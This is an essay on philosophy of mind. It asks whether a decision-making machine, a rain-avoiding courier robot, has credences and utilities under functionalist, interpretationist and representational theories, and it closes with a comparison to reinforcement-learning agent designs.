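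The Principle of Charity requires an interpretation to give Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, by our standards. Lewis's refined version allows for Karl's history. Some common method of learning from experience should lead us from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and Karl from his evidence to roughly his. If Karl's evidence was misleading, the interpretation should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. We and Karl should also roughly share a set of basic values.

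The interpreter knows everything about Karl's brain, but these two principles use only his behaviour and his history of evidence. If they were the only principles, his brain would matter only through its effects on his behaviour.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account requires even less inside the agent. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to its physical state. From the design stance, we assume that its parts will do what they are for. From the intentional stance, we work out what it would be rational to do, given the information and goals we ascribe to it. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict where it will go without knowing anything about its nerves.

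Dennett calls anything we can explain and predict in this way an intentional system. His definition leaves open whether such a system "really" has beliefs and desires, because the predictions are the same whatever we call the things we ascribe to it. He made the point with a chess-playing computer, but it applies equally to the courier.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes how little Dennett's account of belief and desire requires inside the agent. Dennett imagined two robots that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally uses a quite different method to produce the same actions. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs and desires. Dennett wanted this result because, if having a belief meant running a particular program, psychologists might discover that people run different programs and have to conclude that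 people don't have beliefs.

On Dennett's intentional stance, ascribed beliefs explain only as much as the assumption of rationality does. If a courier takes the long path at random on one trip in twenty, the stance predicts the other nineteen trips correctly, but to explain the twentieth we have to look at how the courier works. Stich thinks Dennett's account would be better if it treated beliefs as more than useful fictions and relied less on ideal rationality.

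### What evidence has to change

Lewis later called his 1974 paper too behaviouristic, and Elliott argues that many readers have mistaken it for his considered view. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour. His principles for interpreting Karl described the typical causes and effects of those states.

The word "typical" matters because a state can play a role in most members of a kind but fail to play it in one of them. Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the example of a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. A calculator in that state still has the number in the register even if a defect stops the state from doing its usual job. Similarly, a courier with a broken wire could have a credence of 0.3 in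 rain that no longer affects its route, provided that the same state guides other couriers of its model. A machine that is the only one of its kind would have to be compared with how it might have been.

Lewis gave a simplified statement of the role, which Elliott reconstructs. Let P be a probability function and U a utility function. An inner state S counts as the beliefs and desires described by P and U only if, for any evidence e:

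- agents in S who receive e go into a state described by P(· | e) and U, and
- agents in that new state act so as to maximise expected utility according to P(· | e) and U.

P(· | e) stands for the probabilities conditional on e, which are the credences that an agent with P should have after learning e.

Suppose that dark clouds appear on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry days. If the courier's credence in rain is 0.3, dark clouds should raise it to

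(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

This is above 0.4, so the courier should switch to the long path. If its credence in rain had been 0.1, the clouds would have raised it only to about 0.31, and it should have stayed on the short path. With either credence, the courier should take the short path before it looks at the sky. The credences differ in what the courier would do if it saw clouds, even if it never sees any. Elliott gives the similar example of a man who fears clowns but never meets one. Part of having this fear is that he would run away from a red nose and silly shoes.

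The role also requires evidence to change P while leaving U as it was. Suppose a courier keeps a single score for each path, based on how past trips turned out, and its score for the short path drops from 7 to 5. Its credence in dry weather could have fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, or it could have stayed at 0.7 while the courier came to value a quick dry trip less. If its owner then asks whether to put a rain cover on the parcel, only a change in credence should affect the answer, but the score doesn't record which change occurred. The courier may choose its path well every day, yet nothing in it plays the full role of a credence in rain.

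Functional accounts don't require perfect rationality. Lewis doubted that a real person could store or process as much information as ideal probability and utility functions contain. The common-sense theory requires only that agents make sense most of the time, so a courier can have credences even if it sometimes updates them badly or takes the wrong path.

### One state or many?

Lewis didn't think that a courier with the right role must have one part for credences and another for utilities. In a passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that "the contentful unit is the entire system of beliefs and desires", and that it may or may not divide into smaller pieces with contents of their own. Evidence can change what a whole state represents about the weather without changing what it represents about goals, just as a ship can change its longitude and keep its latitude without having a separate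 part for each.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker also treats a person's beliefs as a single state rather than a list of sentences. This state is usually compared to a map. A list might contain "the gate is north of the pond" and omit "the pond is south of the gate", but a map that shows the first also shows the second. Moving the pond on the map changes its distance from everything else at once. It is pointless to ask how many beliefs the map contains. The comparison makes it hard to explain how someone could have contradictory beliefs, or believe something without believing all that follows from it. Lewis therefore allowed that a person's beliefs can be split into fragments, like several maps that disagree.

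The map comparison describes how beliefs fit together, but Lewis was not claiming that there is a map in the head. He thought belief states were probably patterns of connections between brain cells, and that we use contents to keep track of them as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. A belief state might therefore have its role without containing any representation that a scientist could read. Lewis found the existence of inner representations plausible, but he regarded it as speculation about the brain, not part of what "belief" means.

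### A machine that looks everything up

Block defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one is intelligent. His example is a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Its programmers list everything that someone could type first and write one sensible reply to each. They do the same for everything the person could type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine just finds the conversation so far in its list and gives the stored reply. Nobody could build it, because the list would be far too long, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle. He concludes that the machine isn't intelligent, although it can converse like someone who is.

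A courier could work in the same way. Suppose it must choose a path each morning based on the last 30 days' weather. Its programmers work out the best path for every sequence of wet and dry days, under every set of orders the owner might give, and store the results in a table. The table would have 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion, for each set of orders. A courier that estimated the chance of rain from the number of wet days could instead store one number between 0 and 30.

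For a preference functionalist, the table courier has credences and utilities if its actual and possible choices show the right preferences, even though the programmers did all the calculating. Dennett's test gives a similar result, because anyone who assumes that the courier is rational will predict its choices correctly. The principles Lewis set out for Karl also fit the courier, since they don't depend on how behaviour comes about.

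Causal-role functionalists have to decide how detailed the role is. If credences and utilities must be separate states that interact, the table courier has neither. It records the weather and its orders, but uses these records only to look up an entry in its table. It never forms an estimate of the chance of rain that could also guide a decision about rain covers. Block makes a related suggestion that intelligence plausibly consists in having beliefs, desires and other states that change one another in certain ways.

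The answer is less clear if the unit is the whole system, as Lewis preferred. The courier's place in the table changes with each day's weather, and each place leads to the choice that would be rational given that evidence. So the place in the table seems to satisfy the simplified role, at least until the entries run out. A functionalist who wants to exclude the machine must add something to the role, such as perceptions and intentions with their own causal links. Lewis thought the full role included these, but he never completely specified that role.

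Adding detail might not satisfy Block. He also discusses bodies that teams of tiny people operate from inside. Such a system has a network of states exactly like ours, but he reports doubts about whether it has a mind. The table machine is a problem for theories based only on behaviour, but these bodies are meant to be a problem for causal-role functionalism too.

### The interpretation trilemma

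Even if the courier has states with the right kind of role, something must determine which credences those states are. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue that decision theory can't do this. They assume there is a fact about what an agent believes, and ask whether someone who knew only the physical facts could use a representation theorem to discover it. They find that every existing theorem has at least one of three faults.

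One fault is underdetermination, where the theorem allows several conflicting interpretations. Jeffrey's theory has this fault because an agent's preferences usually don't determine which of two propositions it considers more likely.

Another fault is inapplicability, meaning no real agent comes close to satisfying the axioms. Savage's theorem has this fault because it requires preferences about impossible acts. A later version by Gaifman and Liu needs only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that even these seem impossible.

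The remaining fault is inaccessibility, where a theorem needs information that the interpreter couldn't get from the physical facts. Joyce's version of Jeffrey's theory has this fault because it starts from the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely. Richard Bradley's version has it too, because it uses preferences about conditionals. Someone might prefer learning that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine to learning that if there is beef there will be beer. An interpreter can offer a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but that isn't a choice between the two conditionals.

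Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also report an objection from the philosopher Robert Williams, based on what he calls "bubble interpretations". On such an interpretation, an agent gives very low credence to events beyond its immediate surroundings and doesn't care about them. We might think that the courier wants its parcel to reach a hospital in the next town. A bubble interpreter could say that it only wants to put the parcel down at the park gate, and has almost no confidence that there is a town. The courier would move the same way on either interpretation.

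### Evidence, reasonableness and natural contents

Elliott replies that Lewis's account never depended on a representation theorem, so agents don't have to satisfy a theorem's structural axioms. This answers the objection that the account is inapplicable, since by common sense, agents need only be close enough to rational.

Elliott also rejects the idea that an interpreter must first read preferences off choices and then work out beliefs, because an agent's beliefs might change when its options do. If the owner closed the short path to find out how the courier ranks the other paths, the courier might take the closure as a sign of flooding. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter can't use evidence without already knowing what the agent takes its evidence to be. Elliott answers that the interpreter doesn't have to settle anything first. Experiences, beliefs, desires and options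 all constrain one another, so the right interpretation has to fit them all together, like the solution to a set of simultaneous equations.

Evidence can separate a credence in rain of 0.3 from one of 0.1, as the dark clouds did, but it can't separate the original courier from the one with a credence of 0.6 and state-dependent utilities. After dark clouds, the first courier's credence in rain is about 0.63 and the second's is about 0.86. The long path is worth 6 to the first courier and 4.1 to the second, and the other path is worth 3.7 and 2.5, so both take the long one. They would also choose the same path after any other evidence, because it multiplies both couriers' odds of rain by the same amount. The second courier's odds are always 3.5 times the first's, and its utilities always offset the difference.

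Lewis expected this kind of failure, and added constraints on which beliefs and desires are reasonable. Suppose it has rained on 30 per cent of the days in the courier's long record. In its place, we would have a credence of about 0.3, so Charity is a reason to assign it 0.3 rather than 0.6. The same principle counts against the bubble interpretation, because it would be unreasonable for the courier to doubt that anything lies beyond the gate if it has often gone through and found streets there. Lewis thought basic desires must be reasonable too, and that a craving for a saucer of mud, for no further reason, would be unintelligible.

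Lewis's last constraint is a presumption against unnatural contents. We shouldn't interpret someone as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that this presumption doesn't help us choose between probability functions, and they are right about the two couriers. Credences of 0.3 and 0.6 are both about rain, so their contents are equally natural.

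The trilemma therefore succeeds against anyone who hopes to get an agent's beliefs from decision theory alone. It is less effective against Lewis's account, but that account depends on standards of reasonableness that decision theory doesn't supply and that Lewis only sketched. Nobody has shown that these standards rule out all but one interpretation. Lewis wrote that if someone proved that two different interpretations could perfectly satisfy all the known constraints, he would conclude that some constraints were missing. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to expect anyone to find the missing constraints.

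Standards of reasonableness are also a less secure guide to what machines believe, because their designers can give them strange starting points. Suppose an engineer deliberately stores 0.6 for rain, along with the state-dependent utilities, and the machine responds to all evidence just as a courier with a stored 0.3 would. If it has the same record of rain on 30 per cent of days, Lewis's constraints seem to favour reading the stored 0.6 as an odd notation for a credence of 0.3. The engineer would probably say that the machine expects rain. A philosopher who agreed with the engineer would have to hold that what a stored number stands for can depend on more than its role and what it would be reasonable to believe.

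## What do representational accounts of belief and desire require?

The engineer who stored 0.6 for rain would look in the courier's memory to find out what it believes. Representational accounts support this approach, because on these accounts an agent's beliefs depend on representations inside it as well as on how it learns and acts. Fodor developed the best-known account. Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, states its central claim. For each attitude, such as believing or wanting, there is a psychological relation R. An agent has that attitude to a proposition P if and only if there is a mental representation such that:

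- the agent stands in relation R to the representation, and
- the representation means that P.

The relation is computational, so it consists in what the agent's processes do with the representation. Suppose the courier has an internal symbol for rain. The courier believes it will rain if the symbol is in a memory that its planning process uses as a description of the world, and wants rain if the symbol is in a memory that the process uses as a list of goals. Philosophers call these memories the belief box and the desire box. The boxes are metaphors for roles in processing and needn't be separate places.

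Fodor adds that mental representations form a language of thought. In this language, simple symbols combine into complex ones, whose meanings depend on their parts and how those parts are arranged. Mental processes respond to that arrangement. He offers this as an empirical hypothesis, so evidence could refute it.

This account requires more than a theorist's numerical representation. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the physical state with causes and effects, from its content, which is what the state means. To describe a device as adding numbers, a theorist needs only to map its physical states to numbers so that its changes of state correspond to sums, and such mappings are easy to find. On the view that Egan attributes to Fodor and others, a genuine representation must also stand in some natural relation, such as a causal one, to what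 it represents, and it must be capable of misrepresenting. The courier's symbol for rain meets this last condition if a faulty sensor can put it in the belief box on a dry day.

### Why believe in inner symbols?

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. Anyone who can think that the pond is north of the gate can also think that the gate is north of the pond. Reusable symbols explain this, because both thoughts are built from the same parts by the same rules. If each thought were a single state without parts, an agent could easily have one and lack the other.

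Savage's theorem illustrates how reusable parts can reduce the number of symbols an agent needs. Its acts include every possible assignment of outcomes to states. With four kinds of weather as the states and 20 possible trips as the outcomes, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, acts. A courier could describe all of them with 24 symbols, one for each kind of weather and each trip, and a way of combining them.

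But systematicity is better evidence for reusable parts than for inner sentences. A map that can show the pond north of the gate can also show the gate north of the pond, so map-like beliefs of the kind Stalnaker describes would be systematic too.

Fodor's other main argument is about what beliefs cause. Aydede gives the example of John, who believes that all police officers are corrupt and learns that Smith's brother is a police officer. These two beliefs cause John to believe that Smith's brother is corrupt, not that two and two make four. So what a belief causes seems to depend on what it means, and it is puzzling how meaning could affect what happens in a physical system.

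Fodor argues that symbols have causes and effects because of their form, and that their form can mirror their meaning. He compares this to the way a key's shape determines which locks it opens. A computer can follow the rule "from P, and if P then Q, derive Q" by matching the shapes of symbols, without access to what P and Q mean. If the premises are true, the conclusion will be too. Descartes thought that no purely physical device could act reasonably in all the circumstances of life. Aydede thinks Fodor's account at least shows how one could, even if human minds turn out to work differently. It doesn't show that they do work this way, since a network without sentence-like symbols might draw the same conclusions.

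### The chess program and its queen

People seem to believe far more than they could store. A courier with a symbol meaning "the park has three gates" seems to believe that the park has fewer than ten gates, fewer than eleven, and so on without end. A defender of inner symbols can distinguish explicit beliefs, for which the agent has a symbol, from implicit ones, which the agent could readily derive from them. The harder cases involve information that an agent uses without ever having a symbol for it.

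Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program had no representation that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a program could behave like this without such a representation.

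The information might be implicit in the order of the program's steps. Cummins imagines a repair system that checks an appliance's capacitors only after verifying that its power supply works. While it checks the capacitors, the system has the information that the power supply works, although it has no symbol for this. A chess program might similarly consider its least valuable pieces first and go on to more valuable ones only if it finds no acceptable move. If it rates moves by how aggressive they are, few moves early in the game will score well, and it will consider moving its queen too soon.

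The information might also lie partly in the environment. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" can lead to a house, but nobody could work out its address from them without following them or consulting a map. Similarly, a chess program might have weak tactics for controlling the centre. If good opponents always respond in a way that leaves the queen as the only defence for its knights, the program will bring its queen out early because of how those opponents play.

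Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that even this would be a belief. The program executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches without representing a rule about stretching. Cummins holds that a belief requires a representation in the system that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and that evidence can count for or against. The program's representation of the positions of the pieces can meet these conditions, but the instruction about the queen doesn't.

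This kind of information is often called procedural. One courier might execute the rule "if the forecast is wet, take the long path", while another might represent the fact that rain makes the short path muddy. Both take the long path in wet weather, but only the second can use its information to decide whether the parcel needs a cover, or whether to take the short path when the mud has frozen.

In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, Fodor replied to the chess example by restricting his claim to thoughts that occur as steps in a mental process. If the thought that the queen should come out early were among the causes of the program's moves, the program would need a symbol for it. But the actual causes are the program's representations of the board and of possible moves, which are explicit. The rules that take the program from one representation to the next may or may not be explicit.

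Fodor concedes here that describing an agent as having a belief can be natural, and can predict its behaviour well, even when the agent has no corresponding symbol. Dennett's intentional stance would count the chess program as believing that it should bring its queen out early. Fodor has to treat some such descriptions as loose talk even though they predict behaviour successfully, and he can tell which ones only by knowing how the program works.

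An agent could maximise expected utility without representing the rule for doing so. Some rules must work without being represented because, as Cummins notes, storing a rule in memory doesn't get it executed. But if the courier's credences and utilities are thoughts that cause its choices, Fodor's account requires explicit representations of them.

### Where would a degree of belief be?

A symbol is either in the belief box or not, so the box alone does not account for a credence of 0.7. There are at least four ways to add credences to the account.

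| Proposal | What the courier has | Does it need a concept of probability? | What makes the credence 0.7 and not 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded attitude | A symbol for dry weather, held with a certain strength | No | How that strength affects inference and choice |
| Belief about probability | A symbol meaning "dry weather is 0.7 probable" | Yes | What the parts of the symbol mean |
| Stored number | A symbol for dry weather with a number attached | Only if the number is part of what it believes | What its processes do with the number |
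| Sampling propensity | A mechanism that generates imagined afternoons | No | How often the mechanism generates dry ones |

On the traditional view, someone with a credence of 0.7 in dry weather and someone with a credence of 0.6 have attitudes with the same content, that it will be dry, but different strengths. An animal or a small child could have such attitudes without any concept of probability. But the symbol for dry weather is the same at either strength, so it can't explain why one strength counts as 0.7. The natural explanation is that this strength leads the agent to accept certain bets and to change its mind by certain amounts. On this proposal, a representational account explains what the credence is about, and a functional account explains its size.

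Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, instead put the degree in the content of the belief. They hold that a credence of 0.7 in dry weather is an ordinary belief that dry weather is 0.7 probable, where "probable" means how well the evidence supports a claim. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin, and keeps the result secret. The objective chance of heads on the next toss is 0 or 1, but its evidential probability is a half.

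One of their arguments comes from speech. People express a high credence by saying "there's a high chance of rain", and nobody asserts anything to a degree of 0.9. If we can believe exactly what someone asserts, the chance must be part of what we believe. Their view also explains why many credences are vague. A novelist can describe Sherlock Holmes as tall without giving him a precise height, and a person can believe that rain is likely without representing any precise probability. Finally, their view explains why it is irrational to think rain more probable than "rain or snow". The beliefs about the two chances contradict each other, as "it will rain" and "it won't rain" do.

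The obvious drawback is that an agent without a concept of probability can't have credences. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept this and think that having credences should require some sophistication. But they deny that it requires a concept of evidence, just as a child can believe that it is noon without having any beliefs about time zones, even though the truth of that belief depends on the time zone. On their view, a courier that weighs its options exactly as expected utility theory requires but has no symbol for probability still has no credences.

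Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends a similar view against a different objection, which Jason Konek illustrates with an example. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true, but she can't tell whether the claim is true. A credence of about a half that the package has arrived seems reasonable. Yet she knows that the evidential probability isn't a half, because a perfectly rational agent with her evidence would be certain whether it had arrived. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept a probability of a half as a basis for deciding what to do, without believing it. This reply saves the view either by allowing that some credences aren't beliefs or by denying that Amy's state is a credence.

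A stored number could fit either view. If the courier's planner only multiplies the number by utilities, the number works like a setting for the strength of an attitude. It looks more like part of the attitude's content if the courier can also use it as a premise, for example to conclude that rain is less likely than not, and can question it after learning that the weather station is unreliable. In both cases, the meaning of the number depends on more than the numeral, since a courier that stored Maurice's 7.3 for dry weather and made his subtraction would make the same choices as one that stored 0.7.

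Carr's *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction* argues that there may be no fact about whether the degree is in the attitude or the content. On the theory of content it examines, propositions are labels for tracking an agent's dispositions, as numbers are labels for temperatures. We can describe someone as having a credence of 0.7 in rain or as believing that rain is 0.7 probable, just as we can describe the same bird's flight by its speed and direction separately or by a single velocity. Fodor would reject the comparison, because on his account symbols are physical things with parts, so an engineer could in principle find out whether the courier has a symbol for probability that it reuses in other thoughts.

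### Sampling imagined afternoons

The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted that people could store explicit probabilities, because they would need so many. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, proposes a way to avoid this problem. He suggests that a mind has an internal model that generates imagined cases, and that a credence is the model's propensity to generate cases of a given kind.

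His example is a small network that generates imagined rooms. It has one node each for a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink and a stove. Each pair of nodes has a connection with a positive or negative weight. The network repeatedly picks a node and switches it on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the weights and on which other nodes are on. After enough steps, the nodes that are on describe an imagined room.

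If we keep the window and lamp switched on, 81 per cent of the rooms the network generates have a chair, compared with 24 per cent if we keep the stove and sink on instead. There are 32 possible rooms and 80 questions about how likely one item is given others. The network's ten weights determine all the answers, although it stores none of them.

A courier could use a similar model to imagine afternoons. In one decision rule that Icard describes, an agent draws some samples, adds up the utility of each act across them, and takes the act with the highest total. If seven of ten imagined afternoons are dry, the short path scores 70 and the long path 60. But samples vary, so a courier with a 0.7 propensity to imagine dry weather takes the short path on 70 per cent of mornings if it imagines one afternoon, about 78 per cent if it imagines three, and about 98 per cent if it imagines 100. These couriers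 have the same credence, but their choices come close to maximising expected utility only when they draw many samples.

The courier needs no concept of probability, since it only has to represent particular wet and dry afternoons. Its credence in a dry afternoon is 0.7 because its mechanism would generate one 70% of the time. However, every random process has propensities, and most have nothing to do with belief. Icard therefore requires that the probabilities reflect how the world looks to the agent, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's desires to guide its actions.

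These requirements make functional role relevant again. If the courier's planner counts each wet afternoon twice, the model still generates rain 30 per cent of the time, but the planner gives rain a weight of 0.6 against 0.7 for dry weather, or about 46 per cent of the total. With enough samples, the courier will take the long path. It is natural to say that the courier's credence in rain is about 0.46, even though the model's propensity for rain is still 0.3.

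The proposal doesn't cover every credence either. Icard points out that someone may think an abstract mathematical claim is likely because experts do, rather than because they can imagine more cases in which it is true. But the proposal might help explain some human errors. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that people's probability judgements may be biased because the brain approximates probabilities by sampling.

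### Why causes and functions don't fix degrees

Fodor's account also needs an explanation of what gives a symbol its meaning. Many philosophers try to explain this through causes or biological function. In *Intentionality and Partial Belief*, Tang argues that two leading theories of this kind, which apply directly to beliefs, have trouble accounting for credences.

Stalnaker compares beliefs to tree rings. In good conditions, a tree has ten rings only if, and because, it is ten years old. Similarly, a state is a belief that there is food on the right if, in good conditions, the agent is in it only if, and because, there is food on the right. Ruth Millikan explains what a belief represents by how other systems use it. A frog's visual state represents a fly because the presence of a fly is what lets the frog feed by snapping at the target.

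Neither theory distinguishes a credence of 0.7 in food on the right from a credence of 0.8. If food on the right is the normal cause of both states, or the condition that makes both useful, the theories give them the same content. Very low credences are a bigger problem for both theories, because in good conditions an agent with a credence of 0.01 in food on the right should usually find none there.

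Tang objects to the view that, in good conditions, a credence of 0.7 matches an objective probability of 0.7. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and we don't know which. A credence of 0.5 in heads involves no bad reasoning or misleading evidence, but it doesn't match the physical probability, which is either 0 or 1.

Biological success doesn't require an animal's credences to match the objective probabilities either. An animal with a credence of 0.7 that there is food on the right may go right and eat when the true probability is 0.75. Another animal may have the same credence when the true probability is 0.7, but go left because any food there would be much richer, and go hungry.

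Tang considers two other repairs. One matches an agent's credence in a claim to the claim's probability given the agent's total evidence. This goes wrong for the evidence itself, which has a probability of 1 given itself, although a sensible agent may be slightly unsure of it. The other requires that a claim be true in 70 per cent of the cases in which the agent has a credence of 0.7 in it. This goes wrong if the coin has two heads, because it then lands heads in every case in which we have a credence of 0.5 that it will.

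Tang concludes that theories like Lewis's, which assign credences and utilities together to make sense of behaviour, suit partial belief better. Tang sets aside theories such as Fodor's, which begin with the content of simpler representations. So a defender of inner symbols could say that a symbol means rain because of what causes it, while its role in processing determines how confident the agent is. This account fits graded attitudes, stored numbers and sampling. It helps less if the degree of confidence is part of the content, because something must then also give a symbol the meaning "0.7 probable". If the symbol gets that meaning from its role in inference and choice, a functional account again explains the degree.

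### Degrees of desire

Representing a utility depends even more on relations between states. The zero point and unit of utility are conventional, so no state could represent a utility of 6 on its own, even if it contained the numeral "6".

If the degree of a desire is in the attitude, wanting a trip with a certain strength means wanting it more or less than other things, and the courier needs no concept of utility. If the degree is in the content, wanting a quick trip becomes something like believing that a quick trip is worth 10. But the courier could store the same information about what its owner wants without being motivated by it, so something would still have to connect the belief to the courier's own choices. Sampling doesn't settle whether the degree is in the attitude or the content, because the decision rule Icard describes assumes that the agent already has a utility for each act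 in each imagined state.

Causal theories have trouble with degrees of desire too. On Carr's deliberately simple theory, a desire is for whatever it tends to bring about. The courier's desire for a quick trip tends to produce quick trips, but its weaker desire for a trip by the long path may never produce anything while the short path is better. Stalnaker's and Millikan's theories don't cover desire, and Tang suggests adding a functional account. If a creature believes that only the left button delivers food, and always presses it, the creature presumably wants food. To find out how much, we would need to know what risks it would take to get some, as in Ramsey's method.

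### Same choices, same learning, different beliefs

Fodor's account combines a representational view with a functional one. A symbol counts as a belief because of its role, which Aydede describes partly in decision-theoretic terms: perception typically produces the symbol, and it interacts with desires to produce further symbols or actions. Fodor and Lewis can therefore agree that a state without the right role isn't a belief. They differ over whether an agent whose states play that role also needs symbols to have beliefs. Fodor held that it does, because having a belief consists partly in having an inner representation, while Lewis considered inner representations a plausible guess about the brain.

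As a result, two agents could make the same choices and respond to all evidence in the same way, yet differ in what they believe. One courier might have a symbol for rain with a credence of 0.3 attached to it, while another looks up its route in a table of weather records. Only the first has a credence in rain on a representational account, whereas both do on a functional account based only on evidence and choices. A causal-role functionalist, however, could agree with Fodor that only the first does.

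The implications of a representational account are less clear for the engineer's courier, which stores a 0.6 probability of rain and state-dependent utilities. Suppose that it and an ordinary courier with a stored 0.3 can both compare probabilities and record the result in a log that never affects their choices. The engineer's courier records that rain is more likely than dry weather, and the ordinary one records the opposite. They then draw different conclusions from their stored numbers, which is a good reason to think they have different beliefs. But if the 0.6 does nothing except combine with utilities that exactly offset it, the case for different beliefs is much weaker. Anyone who still claimed that the engineer's courier expects rain would have to rely on something outside its processing, such as what the engineer meant the number to represent.

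## Must an expected utility maximiser store probabilities and utilities separately?

The engineer's courier stores a credence of 0.6 in rain, and the ordinary courier stores 0.3. But when each multiplies its probabilities by its utilities, they get the same four products: 7 and 0 for the short path in dry and wet weather, and 4.2 and 1.8 for the long path. A designer could skip the multiplication and store only these products. The machine would still take the short path, because 7 + 0 is more than 4.2 + 1.8, even though none of the numbers it stored would be a probability or a utility.

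### One courier built three ways

Suppose an engineer builds three couriers for the park. The calculating courier stores probabilities and utilities separately, and multiplies, adds and compares before each trip. The product courier stores the four products, and only has to add and compare. The list courier stores no numbers at all, just a list of what to do after each thing it might observe in the morning:

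- Sky not yet visible: short path
- Dark clouds: long path
- No dark clouds: short path

The engineer worked out this list in advance, using a 0.3 chance of rain and the fact that dark clouds appear on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Today the couriers leave before sunrise, and all three take the short path.

Then the rainy season begins, and the chance of rain rises to 0.5. The short path is now worth 5 and the long path 6, so the couriers should switch. Later the owner fits better wheels, which raise the value of a wet trip on the short path from 0 to 4. The short path is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and the couriers should switch back.

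| | Calculating courier | Product courier | List courier, before sunrise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Probabilities 0.7 and 0.3; utilities 10, 0, 6 and 6 | 7, 0, 4.2 and 1.8 | Short path |
| Rain rises to 0.5 | Probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5 | 5, 0, 3 and 3 | Long path |
| Wet short trip rises to 4 | One utility changes from 0 to 4 | 5, 2, 3 and 3 | Short path |

The calculating courier needs one new fact each time and can work out the rest. The product courier has to change three of its four numbers when the chance of rain rises. When the wheels improve, it has to change only one, from 0 to 2, but to get the 2 it must multiply 4 by the probability of rain, which it doesn't store. In the list, one entry changes and then changes back, leaving no trace of either event, and the courier can't revise the list without the engineer's help or much trial and error.

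The product courier can still respond to some evidence. If it sees dark clouds on the first day, it can multiply its dry-weather products by 0.2 and its wet-weather products by 0.8. The short path then scores 1.4 and the long path 2.28, so it correctly takes the long path. This update requires data on how often clouds appear in each kind of weather, but not on how likely rain was beforehand. The courier could not use a message that the chance of rain is now 0.5, because it has no old probability to compare with the new one.

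An engineer who opened up the product courier would also find nothing that distinguishes a credence of 0.3 from one of 0.6. If they already knew that a long trip is worth the same in any weather, they could infer 0.3 from the ratio of 4.2 to 1.8, but that is an assumption about the courier's utilities that the table doesn't contain.

Separate storage saves more work when there are more options. For 10 kinds of weather and 20 routes, a new forecast changes at most 10 numbers in a calculating courier and up to 200 in a product courier. A list that provides for changes in advance must be very long. If the chance of rain can be any whole percentage, and each of the four utilities any whole number from 0 to 10, a complete list needs 101 × 11⁴ entries, or almost 1.5 million. The calculating courier covers the same cases with five numbers. So an agent can make any fixed set of correct choices without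 storing probabilities and utilities separately, but storing them separately makes it easy to adapt when the odds or the payoffs change.

In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), the economist Arthur Robson points out that an animal that has to choose between any two of N kinds of food could store the right choice for every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 entries, or store N utilities plus some machinery for comparing them. If each entry or utility takes 1 unit of memory and the machinery takes 50, then with 5 foods the list takes 10 units, while the utilities and machinery take 55. With 20 foods, the list takes 190 units and the utilities and machinery take 70.

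A good list can arise without anyone calculating a probability. A courier that can see the sky has four possible lists, each saying which path to take with and without dark clouds. Taking the long path only under dark clouds brings an average of 7.88, always taking the short path brings 7, always taking the long path brings 6, and taking the short path only under dark clouds brings 5.12. If owners copied whichever couriers did best, the first list would replace the others. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* reaches a general result of this kind for organisms that respond to signals. The policy with the highest expected reproductive output picks, for each signal, the action with the highest expected output given that signal. An organism with this policy behaves as if it had credences, updated them on the evidence and maximised expected utility, even if it has only a list.

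### The same designs in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where machines learn what to do from rewards, build all these kinds of agent. A model-based agent resembles the calculating courier. It learns a world model, uses it to work out the probable results of its actions, and plans by combining these with the rewards they would bring. An agent that learns action values merges the numbers further than the product courier does, since it stores only the totals, 7 and 6. A direct policy resembles the list. Training adjusts the agent's tendency to take each action in each situation, and the agent needn't consult any values when it acts.

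An agent's action values can reflect probabilities that it never stores. Suppose a courier gives the short path a score of 7. After each trip, it moves the score a tenth of the way towards the trip's value, which is 10 if dry and 0 if wet. A dry trip therefore raises the score to 7.3, and a wet one lowers it to 6.3. If it rains on 30 per cent of trips, these changes balance out on average and the score stays around 7. If the chance of rain rises to 50 per cent, the score drifts towards 5, but the courier must take the short path seven times before the score falls below 6 on average. Bad luck can also lower the score when the chance of rain hasn't changed, since two wet trips in a row would take it from 7 to 5.67. Smaller steps would make the score steadier but slower to adapt.

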